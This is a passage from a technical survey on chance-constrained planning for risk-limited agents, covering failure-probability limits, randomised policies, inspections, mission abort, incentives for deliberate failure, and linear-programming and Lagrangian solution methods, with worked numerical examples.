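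*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) removes the error by adding one binary variable to the state. The variable starts at 1, changes to 0 the first time the system leaves the permitted region, and stays at 0 even if the system returns. Its expected final value is the probability that the system never left. This at most doubles the number of states. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) points out that the variable is unnecessary if the system can't leave the unsafe state, because the final state already shows whether a failure occurred. A chance constraint is therefore additive whenever the state records past failures. The failure state in the running example does this without an extra variable.

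Whether violations are reversible also affects what the agent should optimise. Schmid, Miller and colleagues give a one-step example with two actions: one has zero cost and is always unsafe, and the other has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. The required probability of safety is 25%. The policy with the lowest expected cost takes the always-unsafe action in half of all episodes, so it fails as often as the limit permits. That may be acceptable if a violation means a slightly overheated building, but it makes no sense for an aircraft. An agent that loses everything on failure has no incentive to fail, because failing earns nothing and stopping earns at least as much.

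### Limits that look similar

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways to state a safety requirement. Some requirements sound like a limit on total failure risk but lead to very different plans.

Limiting the failure probability of each action to 5% does not keep the total within 5%. In the running example, every action has a failure probability of 1%, which is within the limit, so the agent takes 99 actions and fails in 63% of episodes. To keep the total within 5%, the per-action limit would have to be 1.02% for a five-action plan and 0.051% for a hundred-action plan. A per-action limit can also be too strict. A limit of 1.02% rules out a plan with a single 4% action, although that plan meets the 5% limit on the total.

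"The probability of failure at each step" can also mean the probability of being in the failure state at that step. An agent that has failed stays in that state, so the probability at the last step is the total failure probability. With this meaning, the per-step limit is the same as the total limit.

Another kind of limit caps the probability that an accumulated cost exceeds a budget. Suppose each action drains two units of battery with probability 90% and four with probability 10%, and the budget is twelve units. Ignoring failures, three actions can never exceed the budget, four exceed it with probability 0.4%, and five with probability 8.1%. The fifth action drains no more than the others on average, but it raises the probability by almost eight percentage points because the agent may already have used most of the budget. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies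 from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) proves that such a probability does not split into contributions from separate stages. In the paper's experiments, some strategies had an average cost within the budget but more than a 20% probability of exceeding it.

To handle a budget limit, the planner has to include the accumulated total in the state. Xu and Mannor illustrate this with a two-step problem where the total reward must not be negative. The first step gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives +1 or −2 with equal probability. An agent that always makes the same choice succeeds 50% of the time, while one that takes the 0 after a gain and gambles after a loss succeeds 75% of the time. A limit on total failure risk is the special case where failure adds 1 to the total, everything else adds 0 and the budget is 0.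 The state already shows whether the agent has failed, so the planner doesn't need to add the total to it.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) defines conditional value at risk as the expected cost in a chosen worst fraction of episodes. If failure costs 1 and the fraction is 5%, the five-action plan has a conditional value at risk of 0.049/0.05, or 0.98. Limiting this value to 0.5 is the same as limiting the failure probability to 2.5%, so the agent may take two actions. The value is 1 for any plan with a failure probability of 5% or more, so it is the same for a 5% risk as for a 63% risk.

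Conditional value at risk is more useful than failure probability when failures differ in severity. Suppose two plans each fail in 4% of episodes, but a failure does 10 units of damage under the first plan and 1,000 under the second. Both meet a 5% limit on failure probability. Their conditional value at risk, the average damage in the worst 5% of episodes, is 8 units for the first plan and 800 for the second.

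A designer can also subtract a fixed penalty for each failure instead of setting a limit. Geibel and Wysotzki share Otsubo's objection that this leaves the failure probability unknown. They also consider it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in a chemical plant's reward, for example when human lives are at stake. In the running example, a penalty of 94.5 units on top of the lost reward makes the agent stop after five actions, as the 5% limit does. But if each action earns two units instead of one, the agent takes 52 actions under the same penalty, with a 41% failure probability, while the 5% limit still allows only five actions.

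A change in the actions' safety affects each rule differently. The table shows the best plan with a fixed number of actions under each rule, with its total failure probability in brackets, before and after engineers halve the risk per action:

| Rule | Plan at 1% risk per action | Plan at 0.5% risk per action |
|---|---|---|
| Total failure probability at most 5% | 5 actions (4.9%) | 10 actions (4.9%) |
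| Failure probability of each action at most 5% | 99 actions (63.0%) | 199 actions (63.1%) |
| Probability of exceeding the battery budget at most 5% | 4 actions (3.9%) | 4 actions (2.0%) |
| Average failure cost in the worst 5% of episodes at most 0.5 | 2 actions (2.0%) | 5 actions (2.5%) |
| Penalty of 94.5 units for failure | 5 actions (4.9%) | 105 actions (40.9%) |

With the fixed penalty, halving the risk of each action makes the agent fail about eight times as often. The designer would have to recalculate the penalty after every such change.

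### Choosing the limit

The owner has to choose Δ, because the mathematics does not determine it. Even similar missions can have different limits, as the thresholds for Spirit and Opportunity show. Ono and colleagues report that the people responsible for space missions usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure rather than a penalty. They also use chance-constrained planning to compare designs. For instance, a rover that can drive farther doesn't need to land as accurately.

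An owner can start by calculating the best expected reward for a range of limits. Kim and Jang do this to trace a frontier between safety and outcome, and the decision maker picks a point on it. In the running example, raising the limit from 5% to 10% adds about 0.9 units of expected reward per extra percentage point of failure probability. Going from the best plan under a 50% limit to the best plan with no limit adds only 0.17 units per point. The reward gained per point is closely related to the price of failure, which planners use to compute a policy.

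Because the agent can't take part of an action, small changes in the limit often have no effect. Every limit from 4.91% to 5.85% leads to the same five-action plan, and any limit below 1%, including zero, makes the agent stop before acting.

The penalty calculation helps check the chosen limit. Taking five actions is the best plan for an owner who counts a failure as a loss of 94 to 95 units on top of the lost reward. If the agent is a rover worth 1,000 units, a 5% limit is too loose, and the rover shouldn't take even one action for a reward of one unit. If the agent is a program that its owner can restart without loss, the limit gives up most of the reward for little benefit. The owner may also accept more risk for a more valuable mission, so *Vulcan* lets the limit rise with the expected reward.

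### From one episode to many

Even with a limit on the risk in each episode, failure can become likely over many episodes. If the agent runs the five-action plan repeatedly and failures are independent, it has a 39.5% chance of at least one failure in ten episodes. After fourteen episodes a failure is more likely than not, and after twenty the probability is 63.4%. Twenty episodes of five actions contain 100 actions, so the chance of completing them all without failure is the same as in a single 100-action episode. With the shorter episodes, however, each failure loses at most the reward from that episode.

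The limit therefore also depends on how an episode is defined. A designer who divides a hundred-action task into twenty episodes can satisfy a 5% limit in each one without making any action safer. If a failure destroys the only rover, the limit should cover the rover's whole working life. Dividing a 5% lifetime limit equally among twenty episodes leaves about 0.26% for each, which is too little for even one action, while the undivided limit would allow five actions in total.

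A lifetime limit needs an end date because, as Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues note, the probability of staying safe forever is zero under mild assumptions. When a system has no planned end, engineers therefore often limit the risk per step instead. The owner of a large fleet may care more about the number of failures per year or per unit of work.

A planner may also meet the limit only on average across episodes. Arief and colleagues raise the weight on contact risk after each episode with a contact and lower it slightly after each episode without one. They say this satisfies the limit over time but not necessarily under each policy along the way. In the running example, an agent that takes ten actions in half of its episodes and none in the rest has an average failure probability of 4.8%, but the probability is 9.6% in each ten-action episode.

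A fleet that runs 1,000 episodes a year averages 49 failures and 4,755 units of reward under the five-action plan, and 630 failures and about 36,600 units under the unlimited plan. To collect 36,600 units under the five-action plan, the fleet would have to run about 7,700 episodes, with about 377 expected failures. The limit reduces the failure probability per episode by a factor of thirteen, but it reduces the expected number of failures for the same total reward by only 40%.

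## What the stop action changes once risk is limited

An agent with a riskless stop action can meet any limit on total failure risk, because it can stop before its first action. Without a limit, stopping only protects the reward already collected. Under a limit, it also lets the planner randomize between a safe plan and a dangerous one, and lets the agent react to new information before the riskiest step. But if each action reduces the reward, the best policy may be to give up where the owner expected an attempt.

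### Whether any policy meets the limit

Many constrained problems have no solution. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that the limit may rule out every policy. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues therefore run two checks before optimising. They compute the safest policy, and if it fails too often, no policy can meet the limit. They also compute the best policy without a limit, and if it is safe enough, it is also the best policy with the limit.

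If stopping carries no risk, the problem always passes the first check. The owner learns little from this, because stopping at once meets any risk limit, even zero, but earns nothing.

The guarantee no longer holds when stopping carries risk. Suppose the agent in the running example is a drone, and landing has a 2% chance of failure. It can then take three actions instead of five, with a total failure probability of 4.91%, and its expected reward falls from 4.75 to 2.85 units. If landing has a 6% chance of failure, a drone already in the air cannot meet a 5% limit, though one on the ground still can by not taking off.

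If the drone has to fly home before it can stop, stopping becomes riskier the farther out it goes. Suppose it needs one return action for each outward action, and each action carries a 1% risk of failure. A 5% limit on total risk then allows two actions out and two back, and the drone brings home 1.92 units on average.

Late in a mission, turning back can be more dangerous than going on. Suppose a drone's mission takes 20 actions and ends at a second base. After 12 actions, the way home has an 11.4% chance of failure and the way forward 7.7%, so the drone should continue even if survival is the only goal. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) proves more generally that, in its model, aborting is never worthwhile after a certain point in the mission.

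Stopping isn't safe in goal problems either, because an unfinished task counts as a failure. If the task takes 20 actions at 1% risk each, the agent finishes at most 81.8% of the time, so no policy can keep the probability of not finishing below 18.2%. Stopping early raises that probability.

Otsubo uses this stricter definition in a simulation of a robot that must reach a goal without hitting a wall or two obstacles. The safest policy usually takes a long detour. It collided in 9 of 100,000 episodes, and its successful trips had an average cost of 19.34. A policy computed under a 5% limit more often takes a shorter, riskier route. It collided in about 3% of episodes, and the average cost of its successful trips fell to 16.10. The limit was useful here because there was a nearly safe way to finish.

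### Running a dangerous mission only some of the time

Suppose a mission gives a reward of 100 units, but only after 20 actions that each have a 1% chance of failure. Stopping is safe, and a partial mission earns nothing. The full plan fails in 18.2% of episodes and earns 81.8 units on average. Under a 5% limit on failure risk, a planner restricted to deterministic policies, which never choose actions at random, has to stop before finishing and earns 0.

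A randomised policy can do better. Before the first action, the agent chooses at random either to run the full plan, with probability q, or to stop. The policy's total failure probability is 0.182q, so the 5% limit allows q up to 0.05/0.182, or about 27.5%. At that value, the expected reward is 0.275 × 81.8, or about 22.5 units.

| Risk limit | Expected reward without randomisation | Share of episodes in which the mission runs | Expected reward with randomisation |
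|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 5.5% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 0 | 27.5% | 22.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 54.9% | 44.9 |
| 15% | 0 | 82.4% | 67.4 |
| 20% | 81.8 | 100% | 81.8 |

The agent should make the draw before it takes any risk. If it takes three actions first, it can continue in only 13.3% of the episodes that reach the draw, and the expected reward falls to 10.9 units. The episodes that end at the draw have already used part of the risk limit without earning any reward.

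Probabilistic constraints generally require randomised policies, as *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) also notes, but Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues prove that one random draw at the start between at most two deterministic policies is enough. If each deterministic policy is a point on a graph of reward against failure probability, a mixture of two policies lies on the line between their points, and such lines reach every combination that any mixture can achieve. The next section explains how to find the two policies and their probabilities.

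The benefit of randomisation depends on how the reward is spread across the actions. In the running example, the five-action plan uses almost all of the 5% limit. Taking a sixth action in 10.4% of episodes uses the rest and raises the expected reward from 4.75 to 4.85 units. The gain is large in the 20-action mission because no shorter plan earns anything.

### Should an owner accept such a policy?

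The case for accepting the randomized policy is strongest for a large fleet. Out of 1,000 missions, the policy runs about 275, loses about 50 agents and completes about 225. An owner who can bear 50 losses per 1,000 missions gets about 22,500 units, compared with nothing under the deterministic policy. The owner could also schedule 275 missions in advance instead of drawing them at random, and would do better still by picking the most valuable ones.

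One objection is that each mission that runs still has an 18.2% chance of failure. The average is 5% only because it includes episodes in which the agent did nothing. If there are people on board, they face the 18.2% risk.

It is also hard to find an owner whose preferences fit the policy. Suppose the owner counts each failure as a loss of some fixed number of units, on top of the lost reward. Running the mission every time is best if that number is below 449, and never running it is best if the number is above 449. At exactly 449 the owner is indifferent, so a random draw brings no benefit. An owner who prefers the 27.5% policy to both alternatives must therefore care about the average failure rate itself, as a regulator's quota or an insurance contract might require.

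If the agent can stop without risk and can randomise, it can also use any plan, however dangerous, and stay within the limit by running it rarely enough. A mission with a 90% failure probability meets a 5% limit if the agent runs it in about 5.6% of episodes. If that mission yields more than about 4,040 units, the best policy replaces the 20-action mission with this one. Many owners who set a 5% limit would be surprised to find such a plan in use.

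Random policies also face practical objections. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, argues that artificial decision-makers need to be predictable, and gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, say that real applications often demand deterministic policies for reliability, safety and traceability. They add random noise while training a policy and switch it off before use. These objections apply mainly to policies that choose at random on every step. If the agent instead picks a plan at random once, before the episode starts, and logs the choice, it then follows a fixed plan that anyone can check.

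Ruling out randomisation makes the best policy harder to compute. McMahan notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even when the constraint is on an expected cost, whereas the best randomised policy is easy to compute. McMahan's algorithm efficiently finds nearly optimal deterministic policies for expected-cost constraints, which include a limit on total failure risk because an agent can fail only once. For general chance constraints, such as a cap on the probability of exceeding a budget, McMahan cites a proof that no efficient approximation is possible.

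A ban on randomisation can also fail. If a deterministic policy may depend on everything the agent observes, it can use an irrelevant reading, such as the last digit of a temperature sensor, as its random draw. The owner then gets the same 27.5% policy that the ban was meant to exclude. A more effective rule requires every plan that the agent might follow to meet the limit on its own. In this example, that rule brings the expected reward back to 0 because the agent can never run a mission with an 18.2% risk. Whether the limit still holds after the draw selects running is a question for the execution stage.

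### Stopping after an inspection

A stop action is worth more if the agent can use it after learning something. Suppose a mission has one leg left, with a reward of 100 units for completing it. The leg's failure probability is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, and a free inspection shows which. The agent can stop safely before or after the inspection, and the limit on total failure risk is 5%.

If the agent can stop only before the inspection, its average failure probability on the leg is 11%. It can go in 45.5% of episodes and earns 40.5 units on average. If it can also stop afterwards, it can choose to go only when the inspection shows a 2% failure probability. This happens half the time, so the total failure probability is 1% and the expected reward is 49 units, without randomisation.

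That policy leaves 4 percentage points of the limit unused. The agent can use them by also choosing to go in 40% of the cases where the inspection shows a 20% risk of failure. This adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, to the failure probability and 16 units to the expected reward.

| Policy | Failure probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always go | 11% | 89 |
| Decide at random before the inspection | 5% | 40.5 |
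| Go only if the inspection shows 2% | 1% | 49 |
| Go if it shows 2%, and in 40% of cases if it shows 20% | 5% | 65 |

The planner uses the risk limit first on the 2% leg, which yields 49 units of reward per percentage point of failure probability, compared with only 4 for the 20% leg. The objections to the 20-action mission also apply to the last policy in the table, because the agent sometimes knowingly takes a 20% risk. But a planner that refuses to randomise now gives up only 16 of the 65 units, whereas in the 20-action mission it gave up all the reward.

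Without a risk limit, the inspection would be worthless. The agent would go even after a bad result, since an 80% chance of 100 units is better than stopping with nothing. Under the 5% limit, the inspection raises a randomising planner's expected reward from 40.5 to 65 units, so the planner would give up as much as 24.5 units of expected reward for it.

The best policy still earns 62 units if the inspection gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A late inspection lowers the reward more. If the agent has to take three actions at 1% risk each before it can inspect, the expected reward falls to 51.8, because those actions use up more than half of the risk limit.

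Information can have negative value under a chance constraint. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, constructed an example in which both perfect and partial information have negative value, and perfect information is worth less than partial. The inspection problem gives a similar result if the leg's failure probability is changed to either 0% or 8%. An agent that doesn't inspect faces an average risk of 4%, which is within the limit, so it always goes and earns an expected 96 units. If it inspects and the limit applies separately to each result, it has to stop after seeing 8%, and its expected reward falls to 50. Randomising between going and stopping after a bad result raises this only to 78.8.

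The anomaly comes from applying the limit again after the inspection. If the limit covers the whole episode as seen from the start, free information can never hurt, because the agent may ignore it. Critics saw a deeper problem with chance-constrained programming. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* illustrates how difficult it is to explain the value of information within this method. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares it with models that include the corrective action after a bad outcome, and concludes that it is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". The criticism is fair for an owner who can put a credible price on failure, because using a price avoids these anomalies. It is less helpful to an owner who has only an agreed failure rate.

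### When failure is the cheap way out

Because failure also ends the costs of acting, an agent that pays for its actions may have a reason to fail deliberately.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves two results for an idealised agent that knows its environment and receives nothing after its episode ends. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end the episode at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting the same constant from every reward can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour.

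Programming errors can produce the same effect. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of test environments for learning algorithms, includes two tasks in which the agent can end the episode early or continue until time runs out. The tasks differ only in the reward per step, which is +1 in one and −1 in the other. Many programs that learn by imitation wrongly give final states a value of zero, which biases the programs towards either ending episodes early or prolonging them. Such a program does well on one task and badly on the other, so a designer who tests only one may miss the error.

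A riskless stop normally removes the motive for deliberate failure, because stopping also ends the accumulation of costs and uses none of the risk limit. But the motive returns if stopping has a high cost. Suppose a trip home uses 10 units of fuel and the model assigns no cost to a crash. Crashing is then the lowest-cost way to end an episode, and a 5% limit permits it in one episode out of twenty.

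The rule that failure wipes out the total can also make failing better than stopping if the total includes costs. An agent that has earned 3 units and spent 8 on fuel has a total of −5, so it receives −5 if it stops and 0 if it fails. The designer can avoid this by recording costs separately and subtracting them however the episode ends.

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues found that policies that are optimal for the problem as stated can fail deliberately. In one of their simulations, a vehicle must stay out of a restricted area with 90% probability while keeping its cost low. Once the vehicle enters the area, the episode already counts as unsafe, so the vehicle drives straight through. A method by Ono and colleagues, which penalizes every step inside the area, makes the vehicle leave quickly. Both policies met the 90% requirement, but driving through had a lower average cost (7,260) than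 leaving quickly (7,580).

The fishery example is more troubling. The aim is to catch as much fish as possible in 100 steps, with at least a 75% chance that the stock stays above 13 units throughout. A stock below that level almost never recovers. When the stock is in danger, the optimal policy catches the rest. The method that penalizes every step below 13 units waits until near the end and then deliberately crashes the stock. The optimal policy catches 130.1 units on average, and the other method catches 121.7.

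The researchers conclude that the standard problem suits systems that run many times, return to their starting state after each run, and have constraints that no longer matter once broken. A fishery meets none of these conditions, because a collapsed stock is not there the next season.

### Counting the cost of successful episodes only

In June 2026, Schmid, Miller and colleagues proposed a different objective for problems where failure is irreversible. They argue that the battery use of a crashed drone is irrelevant, and that an owner wants successful trips to use little battery.

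The test case is a simulated delivery robot in a 10-by-10-unit square. On each of 15 steps, the robot chooses a speed and a direction, and random disturbances affect both its steering and its position. In at least 60% of episodes, it has to reach a target without touching an obstacle. The cost is the sum of the chosen speeds, which stands in for battery use. Running out of time counts as failure, so a robot that never moves fails with a cost of zero.

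Under the standard objective, the average cost covers all episodes, including failures. The optimal policy has the robot "give up" in many episodes by staying near its starting point, and take a long, safe route in the others. This is the same mixture as in the 20-action mission, except that a failure with almost no cost replaces the riskless stop. The 40% of episodes that may fail lower the average cost without reducing the cost of deliveries.

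The new objective gives each trajectory h, meaning the full record of an episode, a weight a(h) between 0 and 1. The planner chooses the policy and the weights together to

minimise E[ a(h) × cost(h) ] subject to E[ a(h) × safe(h) ] ≥ α,

where safe(h) is 1 for a successful trajectory and 0 for any other, and α is the required probability of success. Setting every weight to 1 gives the standard problem. Under the new objective, the best weight for a failed trajectory is 0, so its cost no longer counts and the robot saves nothing by failing cheaply.

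Fixing the weights at 1 for success and 0 for failure creates a new incentive to fail. Suppose a robot must succeed in at least 60% of episodes. It completes 60% of deliveries at a cost of 10 and 30% at a cost of 30, and it crashes in the other 10%. The counted cost is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 30, or 15. If the robot deliberately crashed instead of completing the deliveries that cost 30, the counted cost would fall to 6 and it would still meet the requirement. With free weights, the planner can give those deliveries a weight of 0. The counted cost is then 6 whether the robot completes them or crashes, so crashing doesn't lower it.

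The researchers compared the two objectives in four obstacle layouts, simulating 1,000 episodes for each policy. The table shows average costs per episode.

| Layout | Standard, failed | Standard, successful | Standard, all | Safe-only, failed | Safe-only, successful | Safe-only, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 16.38 | 9.84 | 6.85 | 16.23 | 12.53 |
| Simple-Slit | 0.68 | 16.23 | 9.46 | 6.75 | 14.31 | 11.39 |
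| Zigzag | 0.72 | 13.30 | 8.47 | 6.83 | 12.63 | 10.16 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 9.21 | 5.85 | 4.10 | 7.04 | 5.93 |

The change in behaviour is clearest in the failed episodes. Under the standard objective, these cost less than 1 unit because the robot hardly moved. Under the new objective, they cost between 4 and 7 units because the robot was trying to deliver when it failed. The cost of successful deliveries fell by 24% in Balls, by 12% in Simple-Slit, which offers a risky shortcut through a narrow gap, and by only 1% in Simple.

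The comparison is not quite even, because the three averages for each policy imply that the success rate was not always 60%. In Simple-Slit it was about 56% under the standard objective and 61% under the new one, so the new policy was more reliable and also had a lower average cost. In Zigzag the rates were about 62% and 57%, so some of the 5% cost reduction may come from taking more risk.

A second experiment in the layout with the gap is stronger evidence, because it varied the reward for success. With a low reward, the robot used the gap, succeeded in 46% of episodes and used 12.41 units per successful delivery. With a high reward, it went round the obstacle, succeeded in 96% of episodes and used 16.99 units. Under the new objective, the robot therefore gives up some safety to use fewer units per delivery when the reward is low, as an owner would expect. Under the standard objective, the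 units used per successful delivery stayed the same at every level of safety, and only the number of robots that remained at the start changed.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues acknowledge that several policies can tie for best under their objective. A trajectory with weight 0 affects neither the cost nor the constraint, so in the example above the robot can crash or deliver in the high-cost 30% of episodes without changing either. One optimal policy therefore succeeds in 90% of episodes and another in 60%. The researchers propose a second optimisation to select the safest of the tied policies. They found no measurable ambiguity in their simulations beyond the smallest examples, because random disturbances give even a bad position some chance of a low-cost success.

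The method also needs the accumulated cost in the state, which brought the robot's grid to 562,500 states. It is unnecessary for agents that earn rewards and lose them on failure, as in the running example, because losing the reward already discourages failure. The weights are for problems with costs, where ignoring the cost of a failed episode would let the agent avoid that cost by failing.

### Mission abort

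Reliability engineers study the closely related question of when to abort a mission to save the system. They usually distinguish the probability that the mission succeeds from the probability that the system survives. Aborting and attempting a rescue makes survival more likely but success less likely (Karimi, Tavangar and Finkelstein, 2025, *New Optimal Mission Abort Policies for Coherent Systems Using Signature*).

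Real risks in this field are often much smaller than 1% per action. Sun and colleagues cite a rate of 4.5 accidents per 100,000 flying hours for medical helicopters in the United States, and about a third of these accidents are fatal. A 5% limit on the total risk of an accident would therefore allow about 1,140 flying hours. They also cite an estimate of one electrical failure per 1,000 uses for heart-lung machines.

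Many studies of mission abort set no limit on risk and instead minimise the expected total cost, with one cost for a failed mission and another for a lost system. *Optimal mission abort policy for the heterogeneous two-component system* (Levitin and Finkelstein, 2026) does this for a system whose two components cannot always be rescued at the same time. The cost of losing the system plays the same role as the penalty for failure (λ) in a problem with a risk limit.

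The agent often doesn't know how much danger it is in. Sun and colleagues model a system that is normal, defective or failed, with sensors that give only imperfect evidence of a defect. Under earlier rules, the operator aborted once enough warnings had confirmed a defect. They prove that such rules cannot be optimal, because even certainty about a defect may not justify aborting. Suppose a defective drone has a 10% chance of failure per action and is six actions from its goal and five from home. It has a 53% chance of reaching the goal and a 59% chance of getting home. Turning back raises its chance of survival by 6 percentage points but gives up the 53% chance of success.

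Aborting becomes much more attractive if the agent can try again. *Optimal Abort Rules for Multiattempt Missions* (2019) studies the balance between success and loss when several attempts are possible. In the inspection problem with the 2% and 20% legs, suppose the agent can abort after a bad result and return later to a leg whose risk is independent of the first. With two attempts, an agent that accepts only the 2% leg earns 73.5 units with a total failure probability of 1.5%. With no limit on attempts, it waits for a 2% leg and earns 98 units at 2% risk, compared with 89 units if it always goes at the first attempt. This policy doesn't require a random draw or accepting a 20% risk.

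It helps to keep success and survival separate. The delivery robot's single 60% requirement treats a robot that stayed at the start the same as one that crashed. An owner who minds crashes more than missed deliveries could set two requirements, such as crashes in at most 5% of episodes and success in at least 60%. Stopping at once then no longer satisfies the constraints, so the planner has to check again whether any policy does. McMahan notes that with two constraints, even finding one deterministic policy that meets both can be NP-hard. The check is easy in the 20-action mission. Succeeding in 60% of episodes requires running the mission in 73% of them and failing in 13%, which is above the 5% limit, so no policy can meet both requirements.

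## Computing a policy that respects the limit

In the running example, a planner can find the best plan under the limit by trying each possible number of actions. Most problems have too many policies for that. A robot with 100 positions and two possible actions at each has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. If a computer can list all the states, linear programming or a method that penalizes failure finds the best policy or comes very close. For larger problems, planners use tree searches, which examine only part of the problem and usually offer weaker guarantees.

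### A linear programme over expected visits

A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums equal to given numbers or within limits. The probabilities in a policy do not fit this form, because the chance of reaching a later state depends on products of the probabilities chosen earlier. Planners therefore use a variable x(s, a) for each state s and action a, which is the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s. Together, these numbers form the policy's occupation measure.

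The planner looks for values of x(s, a), none of them negative, that

maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a).

The values must describe something an agent could do, so the agent must leave each state as often as it arrives there. This gives one flow constraint for every state except the sinks:

Σₐ x(s, a) = start(s) + Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

where start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others, and the last sum covers every state and action that can lead to s. The risk limit adds one more constraint, in which p(s, a) is the failure probability of action a in state s:

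Σ p(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ Δ.

Once the software has solved the programme, the planner sets the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s to x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, b) over all actions b available in s. In a state that the agent never visits, the policy can choose any action.

In the running example, let cₙ be the expected number of times the agent continues while holding n units, and qₙ the expected number of times it stops there. The programme is then to

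maximise Σ n qₙ subject to c₀ + q₀ = 1, cₙ₊₁ + qₙ₊₁ = 0.99 cₙ and 0.01 Σ cₙ ≤ 0.05.

The last constraint means that the agent may start at most five actions per episode on average. The five-action plan starts an average of only 4.90 because some episodes fail early, which leaves an average of 0.099 actions per episode for a sixth attempt. The agent reaches five units in 95.1% of episodes, so it continues from there with probability 0.099/0.951, or 10.4%, and otherwise stops. The expected reward is 4.85 units. Even without the risk limit, the agent would not continue past 99 units, so the programme needs only 100 states and 199 variables.

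With a single limit on failure risk, an optimal policy needs to choose at random in at most one state. If a linear programme has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive variables than constraints. Here there is one flow constraint per state plus the failure constraint. Each state that the agent visits needs at least one positive variable, so at most one state can have two and require a random choice.

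*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) uses the dual form, in which the variables are the penalty for failure and the expected future cost from each state. The method solves two linear programmes. The first finds the right penalty but may give wrong values for states that do not affect the starting value. The second keeps the penalty fixed and corrects those values. The planner then finds two policies that are optimal at that penalty, one with the lowest expected cost and one with the lowest failure risk, and mixes them to meet the limit exactly.

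One test of the method used a simulated vehicle with 121 grid positions, 12 actions and 15 steps. The vehicle had to stay in a safe area with a probability of at least 90%. The safest policy achieved 94.7% at a cost of 11.87, and the optimal policy achieved exactly 90% at a cost of 3.63. The solution was exact for the grid, but when the optimal policy was run without the grid, the vehicle stayed safe in only 86.35% of episodes because the grid was too coarse a model of the vehicle.

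### Putting a price on failure

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a charge. The planner picks a price λ, subtracts λ from the reward whenever the agent fails, and looks for the policy with the highest

expected reward − λ × failure probability.

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary unconstrained MDP, so dynamic programming solves it and produces a deterministic policy. The planner then adjusts λ until the policy's failure probability is close to the limit.

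Suppose the agent in the running example holds s units. Stopping gives s, and acting once more before stopping gives 0.99(s + 1) − 0.01λ. The agent should therefore stop as soon as

s ≥ 99 − λ.

The failure penalty λ has the same effect as the burglar's initial fortune, which the burglar also loses if caught. It lowers the stopping threshold from 99 units to 49 at λ = 50 and to 5 at λ = 94. At λ = 94, an agent with five units does equally well by stopping or by taking a sixth action and then stopping.

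Dynamic programming gets the same result by working backwards. At λ = 94, an agent with five units has a value of 5. With four units its value is 0.99 × 5 − 0.94 = 4.01, with three it is 3.03, and with none it is 0.148. Adding back 94 × 0.05 = 4.7 gives 4.848, which is the best expected reward under the limit.

For any other penalty λ, adding λΔ to the best value under that penalty gives an upper bound on the expected reward of every policy that respects the limit, because such a policy incurs an expected penalty of at most λΔ. At λ = 90, the bound is 4.94 units. If the planner already has a policy worth 4.75, further work can gain at most 0.19, and this can be established before the right penalty is found.

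### Finding the price by bisection

Raising the penalty for failure never makes the optimal policy riskier, so the planner can find the right penalty by repeatedly halving a range. Schmid and colleagues start with a range from 0 to an upper end that is guaranteed to be high enough. The upper end is the best expected reward without a limit minus the expected reward of the safest policy, divided by the difference between the limit and the safest policy's failure risk. In the running example, the safest policy stops at once, so the upper end is 36.6/0.05, or 732.

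| Step | Price tried | Planned actions | Failure probability | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 366.0 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 366.0 |
| 2 | 183.0 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 183.0 |
| 3 | 91.5 | 8 | 7.7% | 91.5 to 183.0 |
| 4–6 | 137.3, 114.4, 102.9 | 0 | 0% | 91.5 to 102.9 |
| 7 | 97.2 | 2 | 2.0% | 91.5 to 97.2 |
| 8 | 94.4 | 5 | 4.9% | 91.5 to 94.4 |
| 9 | 92.9 | 7 | 6.8% | 92.9 to 94.4 |
| 10 | 93.7 | 6 | 5.9% | 93.7 to 94.4 |

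After ten steps, the lower end of the range gives a six-action plan that breaks the limit, and the upper end gives a five-action plan that meets it. The planner mixes them so that the average failure probability is exactly 5%. The riskier plan gets the probability

(Δ − F₁)/(F₂ − F₁),

where F₁ and F₂ are the failure probabilities of the safer and the riskier plan. This is (5% − 4.90%)/(5.85% − 4.90%), or 10.4% before rounding, as in the linear programme.

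Schmid and colleagues also bound how far the mixture can be from the optimum. After M halvings, the gap is at most a quarter of the original range divided by 2ᴹ. In the running example, ten halvings guarantee a gap of at most 0.18 units. A tighter bound, which uses the two plans' failure probabilities, gives 0.0006. The actual gap is zero because both plans are optimal at λ = 94.

Ono and colleagues use Brent's method, a faster root-finding procedure, and keep the safer policy instead of mixing. In their Mars landing problem, the search took about 16 rounds and 188 seconds on average on a desktop computer of the time.

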